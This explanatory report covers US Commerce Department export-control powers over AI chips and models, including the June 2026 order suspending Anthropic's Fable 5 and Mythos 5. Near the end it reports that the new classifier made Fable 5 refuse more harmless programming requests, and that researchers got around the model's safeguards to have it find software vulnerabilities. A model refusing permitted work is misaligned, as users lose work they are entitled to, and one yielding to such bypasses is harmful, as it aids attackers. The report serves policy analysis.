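# The US Commerce Department's powers over AI exports and model launches, and the Commerce Secretary's role in overseeing frontier models

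## The Commerce Department and how export control works

The United States Department of Commerce promotes American trade and industry, and it licenses exports of sensitive technology. A company needs the department's permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad or shares them with a foreign recipient. In June 2026 the department used this power on AI models that customers were already using. On 12 June Anthropic, an American AI developer, disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals. No export control had applied to those models before, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

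The order raised the legal question of whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. It also made more pressing the political question of how much of the government's oversight of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) the Commerce Secretary should hold. Both questions depend on how the department works and on a licensing system whose terms predate commercial language models.

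### The department and its Secretary

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory, houses the Commerce testing centre, which evaluates AI models and now goes by the acronym CAISSI. The International Trade Administration helps American firms sell abroad, so the department promotes exports while also restricting some of them. The basic organisation order of the Department of Commerce (2012) has a separate under secretary for each of these fields. The only superiors shared by the official who licenses exports and the official who runs the standards laboratory are therefore the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary.

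The law gives the Commerce Department's functions directly to the Secretary, except those of administrative law judges, so the Secretary may personally perform nearly all of them. Reorganization Plan No. 5 of 1950 lets the Secretary delegate any of these functions to any officer, agency or employee of the department. The Secretary keeps "coequal authority" over delegated functions unless an order expressly provides otherwise.

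The Department of Commerce's *DOO 10-16* (2022) delegates the Secretary's powers under the export control statute to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS. It also covers the department's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is the main sanctions statute, and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. The Secretary kept responsibility for the annual export control report to Congress and any other such reports he chooses to reserve, along with the right to give policy direction. Two assistant secretaries serve under the Under Secretary, one for licensing and one for enforcement. The President appoints all three, and the Senate confirms them.

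Press reports in June 2026 named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the official who issued the order to Anthropic. Judging only by the delegation orders, he could do that without going through BIS. It is less clear whether the statute that gives BIS its authority covers what the order restricted.

### What Congress authorised

That statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It governs "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department controls arms under separate rules, and the Treasury administers sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that ECRA, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiry date.

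In section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress set the policy that the United States should use export controls only after fully considering their economic impact, and "only to the extent necessary" to further foreign policy or to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security. The listed purposes include keeping items from being used in weapons proliferation, terrorism, military programmes that pose a threat, and deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. The last of these would naturally cover an AI model able to help attackers shut down a power grid.

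Other paragraphs of the policy restrain the department. Under them, American firms should stay competitive in global markets, and the system must be transparent, predictable and timely. Unilateral controls on items that foreigners can easily get elsewhere are "generally less effective", so the government should limit them to specific security and foreign policy interests. A closing paragraph allows the power to be used only to further *all* these objectives. This is a demanding test if read literally, because the objectives are in tension. A ban that keeps a technology from rivals may also shut American firms out of markets in which Congress wanted them to compete.

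Under section 4812, the President "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. He must also control what US persons do, anywhere in the world, in relation to specific nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. The controls apply to transfers of any commercial form, including purchase orders, voluntary decisions and joint ventures.

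This grant is broad, but its main power applies to the movement of items to another country or to a foreign recipient. Section 4812 contains no power over the sale of a product to Americans at home or over a developer's decision to put a new model on the market. Anyone who wants to use ECRA as a general licensing law for AI therefore has to identify an export in the transaction.

The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* requires the President to rely on the Commerce Secretary, the Secretaries of Defense, State and Energy, and the Director of National Intelligence in running the export control system. BIS administers the resulting rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

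### How BIS decides whether a transaction needs a licence

The exporter, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), first decides what the rules require. *Part 732* of the bureau's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets out the steps and lists the facts that determine a company's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The recipient's other activities also matter, since financing or freight work in support of a weapons project can itself break the rules.

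**Is the item subject to the EAR?** The EAR's jurisdiction covers everything physically in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, in the text current on 17 August 2026. A foreign-made product is generally not subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up 10 per cent or less of its value, or 25 per cent or less for most destinations, but for some sensitive items any amount brings the product under the EAR. Certain foreign products made with specified American technology or software are also subject to the EAR, even if they contain no American parts.

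BIS then excludes items that another agency exclusively controls, such as arms. It also excludes published information and software (except some encryption and firearms software), the results of fundamental research, and what universities teach in catalogue courses. Information that does not meet the EAR's definition of "technology" is generally excluded too. Anything left is "subject to the EAR", which means only that it is within BIS's reach. An ordinary office chair in Ohio, for example, is subject to the EAR, but its maker can usually ship it abroad without seeking permission.

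The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists sensitive items in the Commerce Control List and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Exporters may classify their own products and have a right to ask BIS for a classification, but a mistake is no defence if the item needed a licence. Anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that fits no entry falls into a residual category called EAR99. BIS can also classify an item temporarily while it decides on a permanent classification.

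Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on its destination. Each ECCN lists one or more reasons for control. ECCN 6A007, for example, is controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter checks those reasons against the Country Chart, which has countries down the side and reasons across the top. An "X" in a matching cell means that the exporter must apply for a licence unless a licence exception applies. Licence exceptions are standing permissions, each with its own conditions. The chart does not apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, which have separate and stricter rules.

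Even when the chart shows no "X", an exporter must still check who will receive the item and how it will be used. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026), a one-page copy of BIS's own flow chart, places "No License Required" after a further set of prohibitions on certain recipients, uses and activities.

BIS groups all its rules into ten General Prohibitions. Prohibitions One to Three control products and depend on the item's entry on the list and its destination, so they do not restrict EAR99 items. Prohibitions Four to Ten control conduct and, unless BIS specifies otherwise, apply to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. They cover dealings with people who have lost their export privileges, prohibited end uses and end users, embargoed countries, support for weapons proliferation, and transactions that the exporter knows will lead to a violation. Licence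 exceptions generally do not apply to them.

Export controls can apply to ordinary goods because of who is buying them. A California manufacturer sold about $400,000 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes, through distributors, to two Chinese companies on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties to whom exports need special permission. According to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026), the company committed 18 violations over three years and accepted a suspended penalty of $1.7 million in an April 2026 settlement.

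End-use and end-user controls matter for AI because BIS can apply them to products that are not on its list. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private notice called an "is-informed" letter. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was a letter of this kind.

### Exports that cross no border

BIS set most of the definitions now in force in a rule of 3 June 2016 (Federal Register, 2016). The examples below are hypothetical.

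| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner; the term also includes deemed exports | A distributor ships chips from California to Ireland |
| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR onward from one foreign country to a second one; the term also includes deemed reexports | The Irish buyer sends the chips on to Poland |
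| In-country transfer | A change of end use or end user inside one foreign country | The Polish buyer sells them to a neighbour in Warsaw |
| Release | Inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of it with a foreign person | A visiting researcher reads a confidential design |
| Deemed export | Release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | The researcher reads it in Texas |

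A foreign person is anyone who is not a US person. Boston College's *Key Definitions* defines US persons as citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), refugees, asylees and other protected individuals, as well as entities incorporated under US law. Someone who has lived in the country for years on a work visa is still a foreign person.

"Technology" in the EAR means, roughly, the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is a program as a human wrote it, and object code is the version a computer runs. BIS expressly excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export, but sending object code out of the country can still be an export.

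Suppose an engineer in Boston is an Indian citizen on a work visa, and a colleague takes her through a file of controlled source code line by line. Because she is a foreign person and the inspection reveals source code to her, it counts as a release, which the law treats as an export to India even though the code never left the building. Her employer should have worked through the steps beforehand. The code is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States and unpublished, and it has an ECCN and at least one reason for control. If India's row on the Country Chart has an "X" under that reason, and no licence exception applies, the employer needed a licence before the colleague opened the file.

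Small changes of fact alter the result:

- If she holds a green card, she is a US person, and showing her the code in Boston is not an export at all.
- If she only runs the finished program and never sees its source, she has received object code, and there is no deemed export.
- If her most recent citizenship is Canadian, the export is to Canada, even if she was once a citizen of Iran. Under the State Department's arms rules, by contrast, every citizenship she has ever held would count.
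- If the code is EAR99, the Country Chart drops out. Her employer must still ask whether she is a prohibited end user or wants the code for a prohibited use.

Technology can be released in less obvious ways than by someone reading it on a screen. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance for staff at a national laboratory in California, also lists hands-on training with controlled equipment. Under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, a person who shares a password or other access information, knowing that an unauthorised release will follow, needs the same permission as for sharing the technology itself. Sending unclassified files across a border is not an export if they stay encrypted from end to end, to the standard BIS prescribes, and nobody deliberately stores them in a country that BIS lists for this purpose.

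### Penalties

A criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The department set that figure in January 2025, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still listed it on 6 August 2026. Because the limit applies to each violation, the maximum for the 18 brush violations would be at least $6.7 million at the current figure, about four times what the manufacturer agreed to pay. Senators Kennedy and Kim's bill of 24 June 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026), would raise the limit's statutory base from $300,000 to $1.2 million.

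For a large technology company, losing export privileges may be a greater threat than a fine. BIS can deny a person's export privileges, which bars that person from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR and bars everyone else from dealing with them in such transactions. To stop an imminent or continuing violation, it can issue a temporary denial order without hearing the other side, at first for up to 180 days. After certain criminal convictions, the Secretary may deny export privileges for up to ten years.

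### Weights, access and the word "release"

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and the model's architecture is the design that determines how those numbers combine. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that together they make up the whole working model. Someone with a copy of both and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

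Most business customers never get a copy of the model. Their software uses an application programming interface (API) to send prompts over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents. The model runs there and only its answer comes back, so the customer doesn't see the weights or the source code.

AI companies and newspapers say a model is "released" when the company makes it available to users. "Launch" is the better word, because "release" already has its own meaning in the EAR, and either can happen without the other. The Boston engineer's colleague would bring about a release by showing her the source code of a model that had not been launched. A company that launches a model only through an API may let millions of people use it without showing any of them its code or weights. The central dispute about the June order is whether that still counts as a release. In the order,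 the department used the phrase "release of the model" for foreign nationals' access.

Some of the confusion comes from ECRA itself. In its policy statement, Congress wrote of controlling "the release of items" for use in weapons and terrorism, which sounds closer to the everyday meaning of "release" than to BIS's definition. The department can cite that language as evidence of a wide purpose. But the deemed-export rule depends on the narrower definition that BIS wrote, which requires a foreign person to see or learn controlled technology or source code.

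## Controls on AI chips and computing power

Before June 2026, the Commerce Department influenced AI models mostly through the hardware that runs them. Developers need many thousands of specialised chips working together to train a frontier model, and they also need chips to serve it to customers. BIS has licensed exports of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. Chips are physical goods that have to be shipped, so these controls did not at first raise the doubts about "release" that surround access to a model. Similar doubts arose later, when Chinese companies began renting chips in other countries instead of buying them.

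### How BIS measures a chip

The Commerce Control List has one entry for advanced chips, ECCN 3A090, and another for the computers and servers that contain them, ECCN 4A090. BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

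In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of this step. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI models, can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers. BIS counts in trillions, so the calculation is:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, a chip doesn't get a higher TPP just for working on shorter numbers. The H100 processes 16-bit numbers at half the speed of 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both.

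A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a. The H100 has more than three times that. Some weaker chips are also covered because of their performance density, roughly TPP divided by chip area. Without the density test, a buyer could reach the same total by connecting many small chips.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued its first controls of this kind on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. BIS (2022) also required US persons to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China.

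The first thresholds depended on how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. A manufacturer could therefore slow a chip's connections, keep most of its calculating power and sell it to China without a licence. In October 2023 BIS replaced connection speed with performance density and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS widened the list to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need.

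The Biden administration's last major step was much broader. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in January 2025. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, and it also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes how it sorted countries:

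- Buyers in 18 allied countries could have as many chips as they wanted, unless their parent company came from an arms-embargoed country.
- For China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence.
- Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, enough for about 50,000 H100s. A country that gave security commitments to the US government could receive up to twice as much.

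Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per customer per year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A large cloud company could also get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world if it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

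Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule, and that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it. The older controls on China stayed in force. The country tiers remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed them on 19 November 2026.

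### Sales with conditions attached

The Trump administration also reopened part of the Chinese market. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to avoid the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the company disclosed that the government now required a licence for it. By August the government was willing to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

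The H200 is a much stronger chip, with the same TPP as the H100. BIS had presumed that it should refuse licences to export such chips to China. In a rule of 15 January 2026, BIS (2026) switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter may send China no more than half the volume it sells to American customers, and the chips must first pass testing in the United States. The exporter must also certify that American buyers have enough supply, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

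The performance ceiling is just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X (20,919) and far below that of Nvidia's B200 (36,000). Chinese firms may therefore be able to get chips of the H200's generation, but license applications for the B200 and its successors still face a presumption of denial. BIS says it aims to keep China's computing capability below that of the United States and to protect the manufacturing capacity needed to fill American orders.

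For the rest of the world, the department considered offering access to chips in exchange for investment. In March 2026 it confirmed internal discussions about "formalizing" the approach behind its chip deals in the Middle East. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes the proposal under discussion, in which orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval. Larger buyers would need clearance before applying for a licence and might have to accept inspections. A buyer planning to put 200,000 or more of the chips in one country would have to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give security assurances.

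The proposal followed the example of the United Arab Emirates, which had agreed to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. The department denied that it was bringing back the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". But the quick-approval band would have applied even to the 18 allies that the diffusion rule had let buy freely. Very large buyers, however, could have bought far more than under the diffusion rule. At 54,000 TPP each, 200,000 of these chips come to 10.8 billion TPP, almost fourteen times the diffusion rule's default allocation for a country.

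### Subsidiaries and rented chips

A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could instead buy them through a subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia, or rent time on chips that someone else owned there.

In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for chips sent almost anywhere for an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of arms-embargoed countries. The requirement therefore covered chips for a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm. According to a June alert by Holland & Knight (2026), BIS confirmed in 2026 guidance that the requirement still applied after the diffusion rule ended because it predated that rule. In the same guidance, BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing chips they already had, but it did not define the phrase.

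Renting computing power was harder to restrict because BIS had long advised that it was a service outside the EAR, since the customer received no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited in the cloud industry. As demand shifted to renting, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as National Law Review recounts, and new data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

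In May 2025 BIS warned companies that it was a red flag to supply advanced chips or computing services to a data centre that would train AI models for firms based in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS was concerned that the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also said it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training such models.

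A red flag requires a seller to find out more before going ahead, but it doesn't prohibit the sale. Suppose a Chinese retailer wanted to train a customer-service chatbot on rented chips in Malaysia. Under the May 2025 guidance, the chip supplier was supposed to ask what the model was for. If the answers were convincing, the deal appeared lawful.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a 132-page interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule took effect on 19 November, its publication date according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. An interim final rule binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

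The rule's main addition is section 744.24 of the EAR. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for restricted companies. The restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of the 22 countries of Group D:5, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exception applies.

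Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre exceeds the 12 million TPP threshold when it makes a 758th H100 available to restricted companies. The middle columns show National Law Review's estimates. The last column compares each chip's TPP with the ceiling in the January 2026 rule on sales to China.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP | TPP low enough for case-by-case review for China? |
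|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | No |

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting capacity among sites that work as one pool, because BIS adds up "linked data centers". The rule imposes duties on several kinds of company:

- Chip and server sellers must obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.
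- Data centre operators outside the United States need authorisation if they start serving restricted companies above the threshold, even if they bought their chips lawfully years ago. WilmerHale points out that American-owned operators get no exemption.
- Intermediaries matter as well. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS counts computing power rented by a company from an unrestricted country if that company trains AI models for a restricted firm, or provides models to one.

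The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Under National Law Review's interpretation, a Chinese company that rents chips there receives no exported item, because the chips have never left the country. BIS also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. This exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

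BIS can regulate chips that are already installed because the EAR counts a change of end use as an in-country transfer. Under the new rule, an operator in Singapore "transfers" its chips when it begins using them to serve restricted companies above the threshold, even if nobody moves or sells them. Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "significant" or identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

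BIS also surprised many companies with its interpretation of its 2023 rule. It said the words "for an entity" had always covered chips in a data centre where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. It told companies in breach to report themselves. National Law Review describes the interpretation as a retroactive ban, because BIS had not stated it expressly in 2023.

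The two tests can give different results. Suppose a data centre in Thailand has 600 H100s and rents 400 of them to a Chinese company. Those 400 chips total 6.3 million TPP, well below the new threshold of 12 million, but they make up two-thirds of the capacity, so the 2023 rule applies under BIS's current reading. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same company, the rented chips exceed the new threshold but make up only a tenth of the capacity.

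The rule also addresses smuggling and chips designed by Chinese firms. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary may add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight adds that the rule imposes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. For chips made abroad, BIS tightened the foundry checks it introduced in January 2025. Foundries now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer.

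The statute may not support all of this. BIS has a strong case when an exporter ships a server to a country such as Malaysia, because the server is plainly an exported item and BIS has long regulated exports by end use. Its case is weaker when a foreign operator rents chips it already owns to a new customer, because BIS then comes close to regulating a service that it used to call exempt. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale treats that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new legislation.

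### Megaspeed and Senator Cantwell's letter

BIS announced that its own rule had been ordered and written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, although it came out in Kessler's name. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called this unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which relays a *South China Morning Post* report.

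The disclaimer arose from a dispute between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of diverting advanced chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Bessent said publicly that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had for months supported putting Megaspeed on the Entity List.

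Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick on the day BIS released the rule. According to the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she accused the department of refusing to close the loophole that let Chinese companies train models on American chips abroad, resisting the other departments' efforts to restrict Megaspeed, and weakening earlier safeguards on sensitive technology. Citing press reports, she also alleged that the department had suspended an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it.

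Her charge of resistance over Megaspeed has the best support, because Bessent, who serves in the cabinet with Lutnick, gave much the same account. But Bessent is also Lutnick's opponent in the dispute, so he is not a neutral source. The allegation about the investigation depends on press reports and needs more evidence.

The department can answer the complaint about the loophole by pointing to the November rule, which BIS said was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries. But the rule is a weak defence of Lutnick if, as BIS announced, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. On Megaspeed, President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid raising tensions with China. If so, Lutnick made a foreign policy choice that Cantwell thinks was wrong.

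### What chip controls can do about a finished model

Chip controls work best before a model exists, when they can slow a rival developer by making it train on fewer or weaker chips. A tenant with 757 H100s, just under the November threshold, would need more than two years at peak speed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The diffusion rule would have begun to control a model's weights at that amount of training.

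Running a finished model is much easier than training one, because each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power. Those 757 chips could therefore serve many users. A company could also run separate copies in several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold in each, as long as it was not the main user of any of them. If it had the weights, it could also run the model on chips it already owned or on Chinese ones. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American rules, but it has little practical means of enforcing those rules inside China.

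The controls can still limit how widely someone deploys an existing model, since serving millions of users takes many chips. The November rule may also restrict access to American models in one situation. If an American developer rents chips in Ireland and uses more than 12 million TPP of them to provide its model to Chinese companies, the chip supplier or the data centre may need a licence. The developer could avoid this by serving those customers from the United States.

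These controls would not have let the department impose its June 2026 order on Anthropic. The chip rules depend on where a company or its parent is based, while the June order covered every foreign national, including a German engineer working in California. The chip rules also let an American developer serve a finished model from American data centres to customers anywhere.

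## The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 through an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The department had regularly used such letters for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Lutnick did not publish a rule or add anything to the Commerce Control List.

### Is-informed letters

An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement only on the company that receives it, and only for the transactions that BIS specifies. BIS's power to send these letters comes from Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the controls on end uses and end users. Exporters have to ask what a buyer will do with a product, but the government often knows more about the buyer than they do. A letter lets BIS act on that information without making it public.

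Suppose a company in Oregon sells ordinary EAR99 valves to a trading firm in Shenzhen. The Country Chart requires no licence, and the company has no reason for suspicion. BIS then learns that the trading firm supplies a missile factory, and writes to the Oregon company. From that day the company needs a licence to sell to that firm. A rival valve maker that has received no letter and has no suspicions can keep selling to the firm without a licence.

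BIS doesn't have to publish a new rule each time because its published regulations already let it notify exporters individually by letter. The recipient gets no draft to comment on, and the rest of the industry may never learn that the letter exists.

Just Security reports that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and semiconductor equipment going to China. The letters named customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and the department often imposed broader public restrictions afterward. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), BIS sent such letters to Nvidia as recently as 2025 about certain products for China. In those cases the exporter knew which product or customer concerned the government and could continue its other sales.

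### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic sued. Freifeld of Reuters reports that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Officials had also considered export controls on Anthropic before June. In April, Anthropic announced that only a small group of partners would get Mythos, because the model was so good at finding security holes in software. One partner was a South Korean telecommunications company. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, reports that officials considered controls because of this company's access, but held off when Anthropic withdrew it. Semafor's *US releases powerful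 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the concern was about partners too closely linked to China.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

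Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located", expressly including deemed exports. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

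The order was therefore a licence requirement, and it did not apply to US persons inside the United States. Assuming that access to a model is an export, as the department did, an American or a green card holder in Ohio could legally have kept using Fable 5. Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve the same American in Paris, because the order covered every destination. It would also have needed one to let a Canadian employee in San Francisco use the model.

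Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but left its other models running. It said the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic does not mention this period in its own accounts, and the published wording of the letter required a licence before any further export.

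The stated reason for shutting down access is enough to explain the decision. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and export penalties apply to each violation. If the company had guessed at users' nationalities and been wrong about even a small share of them, it could have faced a very large number of violations. The shutdown may also have served a political purpose, as Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

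### The partial exemption and the lifting of the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials online over the weekend and at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Co-founder Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with the government's security concerns.

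In a second letter to Brown on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

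The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. Officials could examine a list of about a hundred known organisations, but they had no comparable way to examine the general public, so for Fable 5 they had to rely on the model's safeguards.

On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw it for the *New York Times*, report that Lutnick listed three steps Anthropic had agreed to take:

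- It would proactively detect and address security risks in the models.
- It would work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models.
- It would tell the government about malicious activity.

The department kept the right to impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The words "should circumstances change" are broad enough to let the department act even if Anthropic keeps its commitments.

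Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for American and foreign partners, even though it no longer needed a licence. The government thus kept some influence over who got Mythos 5 after the legal restriction had ended.

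Both later letters removed the licence requirement instead of granting a licence, so they don't show other developers how BIS would judge an application to export a model, what evidence it would want or how long a decision would take.

### The dispute over why it happened

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials to the problem, and a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke to Amodei by phone.

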